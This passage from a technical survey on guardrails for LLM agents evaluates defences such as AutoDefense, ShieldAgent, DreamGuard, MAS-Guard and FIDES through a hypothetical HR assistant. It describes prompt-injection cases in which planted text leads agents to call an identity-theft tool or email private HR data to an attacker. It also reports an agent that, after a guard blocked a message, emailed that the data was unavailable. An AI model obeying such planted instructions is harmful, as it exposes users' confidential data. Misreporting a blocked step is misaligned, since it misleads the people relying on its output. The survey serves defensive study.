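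Zeng and colleagues conclude that more agents improved the defence in most situations, but their figures support a weaker claim. With three agents instead of one, both kinds of error fell for only two of the nine models, LLaMA-2-13b and Vicuna-33b. For the other seven, one error fell and the other rose, much like the effect of moving a classifier's threshold. Even with LLaMA-2-13b, a single agent achieved most of the reduction from 55.7%.

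Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with GPT-3.5 and three jailbreaks. They call an acceptable answer "positive", so their false positives are misses. Added together, their results for the three jailbreaks are:

| Number of agents | Misses, of 521 harmful answers | False refusals, of 649 acceptable answers |
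| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 16 | 337 |
| Two | 147 | 73 |
| Three | 211 | 24 |

This is the same tradeoff as in the original test of GPT-3.5, but much larger. Wit and Pang suggest that dividing the task may leave each agent without a view of the whole. The false refusals probably matter less than they seem to. Every answer in the test was a response to a jailbreak, so many of the acceptable ones were presumably refusals already, and replacing one refusal with another does little harm.

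Some of the misses are also debatable. Wit and Pang used GPT-4.1 to label the answers. It received both the prompt and the answer, while the checkers received only the answer. One answer named programming languages that people use to write malware. GPT-4.1 labelled it harmful, but the checkers assessed it as factual and educational.

Extra agents also take more time. With LLaMA-2-13b, one agent took 2.8 seconds per answer, two took 5.5 and three took 7.0. Zeng and colleagues explain that the single agent was faster because it tended to skip steps in its reasoning. The benefit of three agents may have come from making the model complete every step, which a stronger model can do in one call. With their more capable models, Zeng and colleagues found that one agent was enough to keep the attack success rate low.

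Adding Llama Guard, a different kind of checker, was more promising. Zeng and colleagues gave it the answer and the questions that the prompt analyser had inferred, and the judge considered its verdict. With LLaMA-2-7b as the other agents, false refusals fell from 37.3% to 6.8%, but attack success rose from 3.1% to 11.1%. A single LLaMA-2-7b agent had about the same attack success as the system with Llama Guard, but 17.2% false refusals.

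The HR company has no good reason to copy the three-agent design. At the rate for LLaMA-2-13b, the design would wrongly refuse about 6,700 answers a day.

### ShieldAgent: from policy documents to rules on actions

AutoDefense judges one piece of text, so it can't tell whether an agent has taken steps in the wrong order. ShieldAgent (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), built for agents that operate websites, checks each proposed action against rules that can refer to earlier steps.

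The rules come from documents such as laws and company handbooks. GPT-4o first extracts each policy with its definitions, scope and source. It then rewrites the policy as one or more logical rules about statements that are either true or false. Suppose the HR handbook requires employees to confirm the recipient before the assistant emails pay data. The rule would be:

*If the assistant sends an email and the email contains pay data, then the employee has confirmed the recipient at an earlier step.*

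GPT-4o then compares the rules with the original text, splits compound rules, makes vague ones more specific and merges duplicates. People may review the result. Finally, the system groups the rules by action, so it doesn't have to test a rule about deleting records when the agent tries to send an email.

When the assistant proposes an email, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and plans how to check whether each statement is true. It might search the earlier steps for the employee's confirmation and have a small model decide whether the draft contains pay data. Code then tests each rule against the answers. Like the Cedar rules that Mondl and colleagues generated, these rules exist before any request arrives. But models still supply some of the facts at run time, so if the small model overlooks a salary in the draft, the code will apply a correct rule to a false statement.

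A broken rule doesn't automatically block the action. Each rule *r* has a weight θ, learned from examples, and the probability of a situation is proportional to

exp(sum of the weights of all the rules it satisfies)

ShieldAgent allows the action only if

P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

where ε is a tolerance that the user sets. Suppose the email breaks only the confirmation rule, whose weight is 3, and not sending it breaks nothing. Comparing just these two possibilities gives the email a probability of 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%, against 95% for not sending it. The difference is about −0.9, so ShieldAgent blocks the email. If the weight were 0.1, the probabilities would be 47.5% and 52.5%. The difference would be −0.05, and a tolerance of −0.1 would let the email through.

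Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate or unimportant, and treating them all as absolute would cause many false alarms. Weighting makes sense for a long handbook that a model has converted into rules. The company should still enforce its payroll access rules separately, because those should be absolute.

The test used about 3,000 records of agents working in six web environments, and human annotators checked the labels. All four methods received the same policies. The figures below are averages across two types of attack.

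| Method | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Broken rules identified | GPT-4o queries | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One prompt containing the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 |
| One prompt for each rule | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 |

ShieldAgent was clearly the most accurate on this benchmark, and it also did best on three others. It names the broken rule, so HR can compare that rule with the handbook when an employee complains. But Chen and colleagues designed both the system and this benchmark, so the benchmark's policies may suit their method.

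Chen and colleagues' headline figures of 64.7% fewer queries and 58.2% less time compare ShieldAgent with prompting for every rule separately. The savings over GuardAgent were smaller, at 27% fewer queries and 46% less time. ShieldAgent took five times as long as a single prompt. A wait of half a minute might be acceptable before a monthly report goes out by email, but not before every payroll query.

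### Risk that builds up over several steps

An action can be harmless by itself and still lead to harm. The HR assistant might copy salaries into a spreadsheet one at a time, move the file to a shared folder, and then create a public link. A check on the last step might stop the disclosure, but an earlier warning would leave more time to intervene.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that estimates this kind of risk without a language model reasoning about each step. A frozen language model converts text to numbers, and a small recurrent network keeps a fixed-size summary of the task so far, updating it as each step arrives. Before an action runs, the network predicts how the action would change the summary. It then gives the action one score for immediate harm and another for the risk that the task is heading towards harm.

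To train the second score, Lin and colleagues labelled the steps before a harmful action as partly risky, with higher values for steps closer to the harm. Because individual early warnings are weak, DreamGuard also calculates a long-running average of this score and an average over recent steps. It combines these two averages with the immediate score by a "noisy-or" rule. With equal full weights, the rule is:

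combined risk = 1 − (1 − immediate) × (1 − long-running) × (1 − recent)

DreamGuard blocks an action if its immediate score exceeds one threshold, and holds it if the combined risk exceeds another. Scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 give a combined risk of 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.76, so several moderate signals can produce a strong warning.

Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using tasks known to be safe, recording the highest score each task reached at any step. If the company has 100 safe tasks and wants false alarms on at most 5% of similar ones, it can use the 96th lowest of these maximum scores as the threshold. The 5% limit applies to whole tasks rather than single steps, which matters because a task with 20 steps has 20 chances to trigger a false alarm. The limit holds only if future tasks resemble the ones in the sample.

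DreamGuard took 25 milliseconds per call on average. Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated it on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and used the same thresholds on three others:

| Benchmark | Unsafe tasks interrupted | Safe tasks interrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| ASB | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |

The SafetyDrift result is impressive but probably rests on few cases. The shares of safe and unsafe tasks that DreamGuard and the six other guards interrupted on that test are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test contained about 27 tasks of each kind. If so, one more false alarm would have doubled DreamGuard's false-alarm rate. If a company installed DreamGuard without calibrating it and saw the false-alarm rates from the other benchmarks, the guard would interrupt between about 9,800 and 29,300 of the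 HR assistant's legitimate requests every day. Lin and colleagues recommend recalibrating with data from the application.

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe tasks, an average of 3.6 steps ahead. On ASSE-Security, where the harm is usually more immediate, it did so in only 34.8%. When a warning comes early, no harmful action has occurred yet, and one might never occur. Early warnings are therefore better suited to pausing a task or adding a closer check than to ending it.

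For known dangers, such as one adviser opening many payroll records, the company should use a fixed limit like the ones described for Dogwood. A limit is easier to explain than a risk score. DreamGuard could run alongside it to look for combinations that nobody anticipated.

### What to do when a check finds a fault

The application can block the output, rewrite it, send it back to the acting agent with feedback, or ask the user to confirm it. The choice affects how much of the legitimate task still gets completed.

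Rewriting an output works if a program can remove the fault without changing the meaning, for example by masking an account number. Otherwise, rewriting can leave the fault in place. In one test by Kachuee and colleagues, a compromised agent added a person's name to a code comment. The ACI-Sentinel filter removed everything except the code from the agent's message, but the name remained because the comment was part of the code. MAS-Guard blocked messages containing the name until the agents produced a version without it. An application that rewrites an output should run the same check again on the result.

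Feedback lets the acting agent correct its own work. Chen and colleagues connected ShieldAgent to a working web agent and gave the agent ShieldAgent's explanations after each step. The share of completed tasks that complied with every policy rose from 45% to 64% on average across the six environments, so over a third still broke a policy. The measure excludes tasks the agent failed to complete, so it doesn't show whether the feedback caused some to fail. The HR assistant could use feedback to correct an answer that omits the manager's approval. It should block the draft while the agent revises it and limit the number of attempts.

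Asking the user to confirm an action is useful when the user knows something that the checker doesn't. Dana knows whether she wanted to email her manager, but she can't authorise herself to see Omar's salary. The request should show the exact recipient, text and attachments, and any later change to them should require a new confirmation. MAS-Guard asks for confirmation when an action doesn't seem to match the user's intent. Kachuee and colleagues withheld every such action instead of simulating users' replies, so their results don't show how often people would approve a harmful action or reject a legitimate one.

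Blocking is the safest remedy for a clear violation, but its effect on the task depends on where it happens. Kachuee and colleagues describe a case in which an agent had to search a research database for advances in quantum computing and summarise them. An instruction added to the request told it to call an identity-theft tool. Without added checks, the agent made the call. Seven of the nine defences tested prevented it, and Kachuee and colleagues describe what three of them did to the research task:

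| Defence | Intervention | What happened to the research task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAS-Guard | Blocked the request before the agent made a plan | No tool ran |
| ToolSafe | Blocked the harmful call | The agent did not return to the task |
| Delimiter | Marked the request as untrusted text | The search ran, but the summary tool did not |

All three count as complete successes when measured by attack success rate, but only Delimiter left any of the task done. Kachuee and colleagues chose cases where defences disagreed, so this case shows how outcomes can differ but not how often they do. It also doesn't make Delimiter the best choice, because with the same acting model Delimiter worked well on some benchmarks but made little difference to attack success on two others, ACIArena and AgentLeak. An application could complete more of the task by removing the added instruction and restarting from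 the legitimate part of the request, if it can reliably separate the two.

Blocking can also damage a task that contains no attack. In another case, a user asked for the departments of the five employees with the highest ID numbers to be emailed to the company's internal audit address. One agent queried the database, and an orchestrating agent was supposed to send the result in an internal message to a third agent, which would email it. The user had authorised every step, and the message contained only the requested fields. MAS-Guard allowed the message. AgentDoG-1.5, a later version of the specialist guard AgentDoG, allowed the query but blocked the message. The third agent sent the email anyway, stating that the department data was unavailable.

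The audit team would have no reason to suspect a false refusal, and a log that counted sent emails would record a success. When a check blocks a message, the orchestrator should therefore also stop the steps that depend on that message. In the HR assistant, the orchestrator should hold the email and tell the employee which part of her request failed.

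## Handling personal and confidential data

Most checks have to read the data they judge, and in the HR assistant that data is often an employee's pay. Adding a checker can therefore reduce one risk while giving one more component a copy of the data the company wants to protect.

### Where one salary goes

Lee, Omar's manager, asks the assistant to email Omar's salary to the pay-review team. The access rule permits the query, and the payroll server returns 61,000. The figure then spreads:

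| Step | Where a copy appears | What receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The payroll tool returns the record | Query result | The injection screener |
| The application adds the result to the prompt | Prompt | The acting model, when it drafts the email and again when it writes the answer |
| The model proposes the email | Draft | The check on email content |
| The email leaves | Email | The pay-review team and the mail server |
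| The assistant confirms to Lee what it sent | Answer | The check on answers, then Lee |
| Each component records its input | Logs | Anyone who can read the logs |

Five model inputs have now contained the salary, and three of them went to checkers. The recipient rule does not receive the salary, because it needs only the address and the fact that a payroll query ran. If a third of the 100,000 daily requests involve payroll and each leaves five copies, the logs gain about 165,000 entries with pay data every day. The platform staff who read those logs have no right to see anyone's pay. If an outside supplier runs one of the checkers, the salary also leaves the company.

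Copies of personal data in message history are easy to overlook. Kachuee and colleagues note that the earlier messages given to MAS-Guard's expert on actions may contain values from past tool calls. The expert could therefore receive Omar's salary while judging an unrelated email.

The easiest way to protect personal data is to fetch less of it. A payroll record may also contain a bank account number, a home address and sick leave. If the tool returns only the salary, none of the five inputs contains those other details.

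### What agents pass to one another

If the company splits the assistant into a payroll agent and an email agent, the salary also passes between them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measures how much unnecessary data agents share this way, using 1,000 scenarios written for healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The median scenario contained 29 sensitive fields, of which the task required three. A leak was any appearance of the other fields. Five models ran each scenario both as a single agent and as a coordinator with one worker.

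| Where they looked | Runs with a leak |
| --- | --- |
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, two agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Any of these three places, two agents | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, the final output was clean but a message or the memory contained a leak. Since 68.9% of the runs leaked somewhere, a check on outputs would miss about 61% (41.7/68.9) of the runs that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check would miss, but it is a share of all runs.

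Messages leaked data about as often without an attack (69.3% of runs) as with one (66% to 71%), so most of the oversharing came from agents doing ordinary work. In a smaller sample, the models put unneeded data into tool calls in 62% to 86% of scenarios, and into logs even more often.

These figures come from older models, such as GPT-4o, and the rate for messages ranged from 28.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% with Mistral Large. They also measure oversharing, which is less serious than a breach. If a payroll agent sends Omar's address to the email agent, it breaks a rule about minimising data and creates another place from which the address could leak, but nobody outside the application has seen it.

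### Detecting personal data

Code can mask a salary in a query result without any detection, because the salary is in a known column. Free text, such as an appraisal or a chat message, is harder because the personal data must first be found. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, uses an analyser to look for it. The analyser uses patterns and checksums for items with a fixed format, such as bank account numbers, and a trained language-processing model for names and places. For each item, it returns the type, the position in the text and a confidence score. An anonymiser then removes the item, masks part of it, encrypts it or replaces it with a label such as "[PERSON]".

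Presidio would probably find the name in "Omar earns 61,000", but a salary looks like any other number. The company could add a pattern for numbers near words like "earns" or "salary", but that pattern would still miss the salary in "Omar is on a little over sixty thousand".

El Yagoubi and colleagues found that such rewording is common. On 1,000 pieces of text from agents' work, pattern matching and name recognition together caught 18% of leaks. Eight of those 18 percentage points came from artificial markers planted for the test, which real data wouldn't contain. A prompted language model caught 92.6%, but it also wrongly flagged harmless text, at a rate the paper gives as 4.8% in one place and 6.2% in another. At the lower rate, checking one message in each of the HR assistant's 33,000 daily payroll requests would produce about 1,600 false flags, and the checking model would also read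 everyone's pay.

### Replacing values with placeholders

Masking the salary permanently would make Lee's email useless. The application can instead use reversible placeholders, which engineers often call tokens (a third meaning of that word):

1. Code replaces 61,000 in the query result with "SALARY_1" and stores the pair in a table that only this request can use.
2. The acting model drafts an email that says "Omar's salary is SALARY_1".
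3. The checks run on the draft and its recipient.
4. If they allow the email, code puts 61,000 back just before the email leaves. The logs keep the placeholder.

Now none of the five model inputs contains the figure. The table still does, so the application should delete the table when the request ends. The application should also apply the recipient rule before restoring the value, because otherwise it would send a real salary to whatever address the model chose. If the model garbles a placeholder, the application should hold the email.

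Redaction takes evidence away from later checks, and the amount depends on what replaces the value:

| What the checker reads | What it can still judge | What it can no longer judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "[REMOVED]" | Whether the surrounding text contains an instruction | Whether the email contains pay data |
| "[SALARY]" | Whether the email contains pay data | Whose pay it is |
| "[SALARY of employee 4417]" | Whether Lee asked for this person's pay | Whether the figure is correct or above a limit |
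| "61,000" | All of these, with access to the records | Nothing |

The third form suits the HR company's check on email content, which has to compare the draft with the request but doesn't need the amount. Code can do the comparisons that need the real value. For example, it can test whether 61,000 is below the minimum for Omar's grade and pass on only "yes" or "no".

An email address outside the company is a useful clue that a document contains an injected instruction. If a redactor replaces the address with "[EMAIL]", the injection screener loses that clue. A label such as "[EMAIL outside the company]" preserves it. If no label works for both checkers, the company needs a rule for which one takes precedence.

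### Where to redact

Many products redact only the final answer. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared defences on a set of harmless scenarios. A filter on final outputs cut leaks in those outputs from 48% to 1%, but leaks inside the application stayed at 31% because the filter never processed that text. Telling the agents to respect privacy reduced output leaks to 19% but internal leaks only to 29%.

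They then built a filter for messages between agents and for shared memory. It masked every sensitive field the receiving agent didn't need. In 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. This is a good result, but the filter had a list of the sensitive fields and of what each task required. In 50 other scenarios, agents that were banned from sharing any sensitive data with each other completed only 35% to 65% of tasks.

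For the HR assistant, the best place to redact is immediately after the access rule permits the query. The rule needs the real employee number, but nothing after it needs the salary until the email is sent. Free text should go through a detector at the same point, before it reaches the screener or the acting model. The company should also redact logs as it writes them, because salaries would stay readable until any later cleanup.

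### Leaks while working for an entitled user

Redaction reduces the number of copies but doesn't determine who may receive the restored value. User permissions don't determine this either, because they only control who can fetch a record, not where it goes next. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested this gap with an HR database that had a public table and a private one that only requests from privileged users could reach. One agent queried the database, another sent emails, and an orchestrating agent directed both. The attacker had no access to the private table but could plant text in the public one and wait for the agents to read it while working for a privileged user.

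Four of the five models sent private data to the attacker at least once. When the attacker didn't know the database's layout, GPT-4.1-mini leaked about once every 7 to 9 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash once every 14 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once every 34 to 56. The model o4-mini leaked only when the attacker knew the layout, about once every 500 queries. Naik and colleagues calculate that even this rate could cause a leak within five days at a company of 100 people. That assumes everyone makes one query a day that touches the planted text, which is probably pessimistic.

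Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked private data by email, but it did leak in a version without the email agent, where the attacker tried to get private data copied into the public table. Writes to a shared table therefore need a check, just as emails do.

The choice of model for reading the database mattered more than the choice of orchestrating model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini reading the database, the system leaked once in 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model had reworded the planted text, so the version that reached the stronger model showed no sign of being hostile. With the roles reversed, leaks were rare or absent.

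Newer models vary just as much. Kachuee and colleagues rebuilt this test and scored each attack from 0 (no exposure) to 1 (complete exposure). Without added checks, the average score was 0.001 for GPT-5.6-Terra and 0.163 for Grok-4.3.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the label wherever data can leave the system. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that list who may read the data and record whether it is trusted or might contain hostile text.

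Suppose Omar's salary has the readers {Omar, Lee, pay-review team}, and Priya's has {Priya, Dana, pay-review team}. When the assistant combines data, the result may go only to people who may read every part of it:

readers of the result = readers of *x* ∩ readers of *y*

An average of the two salaries therefore has one permitted reader, the pay-review team. The result is trusted only if both inputs are.

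At each exit, code applies two rules:

- **Confidentiality:** every recipient must be among the data's permitted readers.
- **Trust:** an action with consequences may run only if trusted data alone led the model to choose it.

The confidentiality rule would stop an email with Omar's salary to an outside address, even if planted text had compromised every model in the application. It would not stop planted text from triggering an unwanted email to the pay-review team, so the trust rule is also necessary. Code can apply the confidentiality rule using only the label and the recipient, without reading the confidential data.

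Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's output, so the output has to inherit the labels of everything in the prompt. Once the assistant has read one untrusted document, it can't send any more emails in that conversation. Once it has read both salaries, even a note about canteen hours may go only to the pay-review team.

### FIDES and CaMeL

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, avoids much of this by hiding data from the model that plans the work. Suppose Lee wants the assistant to email the pay-review team Omar's salary and a summary of his appraisal, which contains comments from colleagues and is therefore untrusted:

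1. The planning model calls the payroll and document tools.
2. The application stores the results as `salary_1` and `appraisal_1`, with their labels, and gives the planning model only these names.
3. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise `appraisal_1`. The application stores the summary as `summary_1`, with the appraisal's label.
4. The planning model proposes an email to the pay-review team containing `salary_1` and `summary_1`.
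5. Code checks the labels, inserts the real text and sends the email.

An instruction hidden in the appraisal could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a recipient or start another action. FIDES hides a result only if the result's label is stricter than the conversation's current label, so a trusted public document would stay visible.

When the next step depends on hidden data, the planning model may ask the second model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, and read the answer. One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but 17 can identify one salary among 100,000 possible values, so the company should limit the number of questions. FIDES also doesn't control what people infer from an action. For example, if the assistant sends a reminder only to employees who earn less than 50,000, the reminder reveals something about their pay.

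The second model still reads the hidden text, so a company that uses an outside service for this model has to trust the supplier with the data. Costa and colleagues assume that no attacker can observe the models' inputs or outputs. They also hid only untrusted data in their tests, so the results don't show how well agents work when the application hides data because it is confidential.

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) uses a similar division. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both systems as ways to keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context. In CaMeL, the planning model writes a plan from the user's request, and a separate program, the interpreter, carries it out. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and short Python functions allow or deny each tool call. *Open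 Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's plans, written in a restricted form of Python, are hard to analyse before they run, which prevents strong guarantees about where data will go.

### What labels cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The figures for harmless tasks below are simple averages of their results in four environments.

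| System | Successful injections | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and exit rules | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES without exit rules | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES with exit rules | 0 | 50.0% |

The exit rules stopped the remaining attacks, and hiding data recovered some of the tasks that the rules would otherwise have blocked. Costa and colleagues emphasise the 8-point gain in task completion over the ordinary agent with the same rules, which rose to 16 points with the reasoning model o1. The company also needs to know the loss from adding FIDES to an unprotected assistant, which was 34 points with GPT-4o. Some of these failures were intentional, such as refusing to make a payment based on instructions in an untrusted file. In others, the model confused the names of hidden values.

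Kachuee and colleagues tested FIDES with a current model, GPT-5.6-Terra:

| | No added checks | FIDES | MAS-Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success on AgentLeak | 23.1% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Attack success on all six benchmarks | 27.1% | 8.2% | 4.8% |
| Success on harmless tasks, all six benchmarks | 50.0% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| Correct answers on OverThink, harmless questions | 81.3% | 49.1% | 80.7% |

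FIDES had no leaks in AgentLeak's 666 adversarial cases, which is strong evidence for keeping data out of the planning model's context. However, this version of the benchmark covered only final outputs, messages between agents, and tool inputs and outputs. It did not cover memory, logs or saved files, so the HR company would still have to redact its logs.

More than four fifths of the harmless tasks that FIDES lost were in OverThink, where an agent answers questions from retrieved documents. Hiding those documents from the planning model probably explains most of the loss. This matters for the HR assistant because it spends much of its time answering questions from the leave policy. The company should label its own published policies as trusted and readable by all employees, so that the assistant can read them directly. It should hide only payroll results and documents that outsiders or colleagues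 can edit.

### Judging content by role

Labels work well for database fields, but someone has to label free text. MAS-Guard's role and topic checks can judge free text without labels. On AgentLeak, the local experts alone reduced attack success from 23.1% to 10.2%, the role and topic checks alone reduced it to 5.7%, and the two together reduced it to 4.4%. In one case, an agent sent a colleague an ordinary draft letter that included a social security number. The local experts allowed it because a leak needn't look like an attack, but the role and topic checks blocked it.

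The role check blocked a harmless document request on the grounds that the agent was collecting too much data. Code that compared the field names with the scenario's list of permitted fields would have let the request through. The HR company should therefore check payroll fields with code and use a model only to check free text, after salaries have been replaced with placeholders.

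## Connecting the agents and counting the cost of coordination

In the HR assistant, an ordinary question about leave goes through seven checks. The times below are invented, like the company's other figures.

| Check | Time | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | 5 ms | The login session |
| Traffic | 5 ms | The employee's identity, from the access check |
| Redaction | 30 ms | The message |
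| Screening | 60 ms | The message, preferably after redaction |
| Policy | 300 ms | The answer |
| Leak | 80 ms | The answer, the employee's rights |
| Source support | 400 ms | The answer, the leave policy |

The last three checks look for forbidden content, other people's data and unsupported claims, in that order. Run one after another, the seven checks add 880 ms to the time the acting model takes to write the answer.

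Some checks have to wait for others. The traffic limit counts requests per employee, so it can't run until the employee is identified. Redaction changes the text that the screener reads, so it has to run before the screener. The three checks on the answer all need the finished text but not one another's verdicts, so they can run at the same time. That would not work if one of them could change the answer. If the leak check masked a name, for example, the other two might approve a version that no employee sees.

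### Four arrangements

Running the checks in sequence is the easiest arrangement to understand and debug. Gao and colleagues use it in their assistant for finding satellite images, where one checking agent examines each message before the answering agents receive it and then examines their reply. A blocked request stops at the first failed check, so the company doesn't pay for the remaining checks. But stopping early saves little when almost every request passes. If the policy check blocks 1% of answers, running it before the source-support check avoids 1% of the source-support calls and delays the other 99% of answers by 300 ms.

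Running checks in parallel reduces the wait to that of the slowest check in each group:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Added delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All in sequence | 5 + 5 + 30 + 60 + 300 + 80 + 400 | 880 ms |
| As much overlap as possible | 5 + 5 + 60 + 400 | 470 ms |
| The same, but redaction before screening | 5 + 5 + 30 + 60 + 400 | 500 ms |
| Redaction first, then screening alongside the acting model | 5 + 5 + 30 + 400 | 440 ms |

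The 470 ms version is less private because the screener starts before redaction finishes, so it reads any account numbers and salaries in the original text. Waiting for redaction adds only 30 ms, and the company should accept that delay, especially if an outside supplier runs the screener. Most of the time saved comes from the three checks on the answer, which take 400 ms together instead of 780.

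A supervisor can also select only the checks that a request needs. In MAS-Guard, code selects them by event type. A language model could do this too, but it would probably be too slow here. Suppose only 40% of answers draw on the leave policy and need the source-support check. Skipping the check for the rest cuts their wait from 400 ms to 300 ms, which saves an average of 60 ms across all answers. A model that took 200 ms to select the checks would add more time than it saved, and if it wrongly skipped a check, the mistake might go undetected. Code can look up whether the assistant retrieved any policy passages, which takes almost no time and avoids 60,000 source-support calls a day.

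The fourth arrangement starts the acting model at the same time as the input checks and holds the model's answer until the checks finish. The 60 ms of screening then add nothing to the wait, because the model takes longer than that to write an answer. If the screener blocks 1.5% of requests, the model's work on those requests is wasted. If the application cancels the model call as soon as a request is blocked, the model will have written only about three tokens at 50 a second, so most of the wasted work is in reading the prompt.

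### Parallel and blocking checks in two toolkits

NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, part of the NeMo Guardrails documentation, calls this fourth arrangement "speculative generation". If the input checks finish first and find the message unsafe, the toolkit cancels the model call. If the model finishes first, the toolkit waits for the checks and discards the answer if they find the message unsafe. Checks on the answer always run afterwards. In NVIDIA's example, 2% of requests are unsafe, so the other 98% get a faster answer.

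The feature is experimental and has restrictions that matter to the HR company. It doesn't work with streamed answers, and it needs a newer engine that supports built-in checks only for content safety, permitted topics and jailbreaks, not for masking personal data. If a configuration includes an unsupported check, the toolkit issues a warning and falls back to its older engine, unless the developer has set it to raise an error. A company could therefore believe that its checks overlap when they run in sequence.

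The older engine can also run checks in parallel, with separate settings for input and output. NVIDIA recommends this for independent checks that spend most of their time waiting for an outside service. It warns against running input checks in parallel if they change the text, as the HR company's redaction step does, because the result can then depend on which check finishes first.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, gives developers a similar choice between blocking checks, which finish before the main agent starts, and parallel checks, which run beside it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking checks when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

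The risk comes mainly from tools. The HR assistant could let the model start early and run a payroll query once the access rule has allowed it, but it should hold every email until all verdicts have arrived.

The SDK's input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and its output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the HR company split its assistant into separate agents, the payroll agent could receive the employee's message and pass a salary to the email agent without either check running on that handover. OpenAI therefore recommends placing checks next to any tool that has side effects.

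### Slow calls and long tasks

An average response time doesn't show how long the slowest calls take. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard built for speed, which returns a single token, reuses the stored result of processing its fixed instructions, and limits the length of its input. In the reported tests, the guard's median time was 19 to 25 ms depending on the load, but one call in ten took longer than 57 to 61 ms. These figures exclude network and application delays.

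Suppose each of the HR company's three answer checks takes three times as long as usual in 10% of calls. A slow leak check would take 240 ms, which wouldn't delay the answer because the source-support check takes 400 ms anyway. A slow policy check would take 900 ms and a slow source-support check 1,200 ms. If these two are slow independently, 19% of answers (1 − 0.9²) would be delayed. Checks that share a busy server would tend to be slow together, which would delay fewer answers.

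The delay also grows with the number of steps, because the application has to check each tool call. Published measurements of this cost vary widely:

- *StepGuard* (2026) reports 0.6 seconds per check and 4.22 checks per task on AgentDojo. This adds 2.5 seconds to each task, or 7% of the total time.
- *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports 1.57 seconds per step, beside an acting agent that takes 3.75 seconds. Checking therefore accounts for about 30% of their combined time.
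- *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), on models that control robots, found almost no delay from pure rules, 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task from small trained guards, and 22.81 seconds from a guard that reasoned about every movement.

Much of the difference depends on how much the guard writes. In the *SAFETY SENTRY* tests, Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds per step, but it returned just a verdict of about three tokens. The slower guard wrote 78 tokens on average, including a reason and, where needed, a question for the user. This extra text is worth having before the HR assistant sends an email, but not before every query.

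A check can also save time. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that agents took fewer steps when given a guard's feedback, although the feedback lengthened the acting model's input by much less than double. It attributes the reduction in steps to agents wasting fewer of them on goals an attacker had planted.

### Model tokens per request

Suppose the acting model reads 2,700 tokens, including 1,500 tokens of policy passages, and writes an answer of 300. The checks might use:

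| Check | Tokens read | Tokens written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screening (message and passages) | 1,600 | 1 |
| Leak | 300 | 1 |
| Policy | 1,100 | 50 |
| Source support | 2,300 | 200 |

The total is about 5,550 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the answer itself. The first two checks use small classifiers, which need little compute. The two prompted checks use 3,650 tokens, or 365 million a day if they run on every request. About 1,300 of the 3,650 tokens are fixed instructions, so reusing stored results, as in *Persona Guardrail*, would reduce computation. Running the source-support check only on the 40% of answers that need it would save another 150 million tokens a day.

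Sending every agent the whole conversation would increase the cost considerably. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that code-review systems with five agents use 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run, of which 29% to 38% is context sent to agents that don't use it. Code review is a form of checking, so these figures are more relevant to the HR assistant than most measurements of coordination.

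### Coordination costs in task work

Most published figures on coordination come from agents that share a task, not from agents that check one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several:

| Organisation | Turns per task | Overhead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% |
| Several agents working independently | – | 58% |
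| Agents that communicate directly | 26.1 | 263% |
| Agents under a central coordinator | 27.7 | 285% |
| Both kinds of communication | 44.3 | 515% |

The overhead figures match the increase in turns. All the systems used about the same number of reasoning tokens in total, 4,800 on average, so a single agent had about 670 per turn and agents under a coordinator had about 170.

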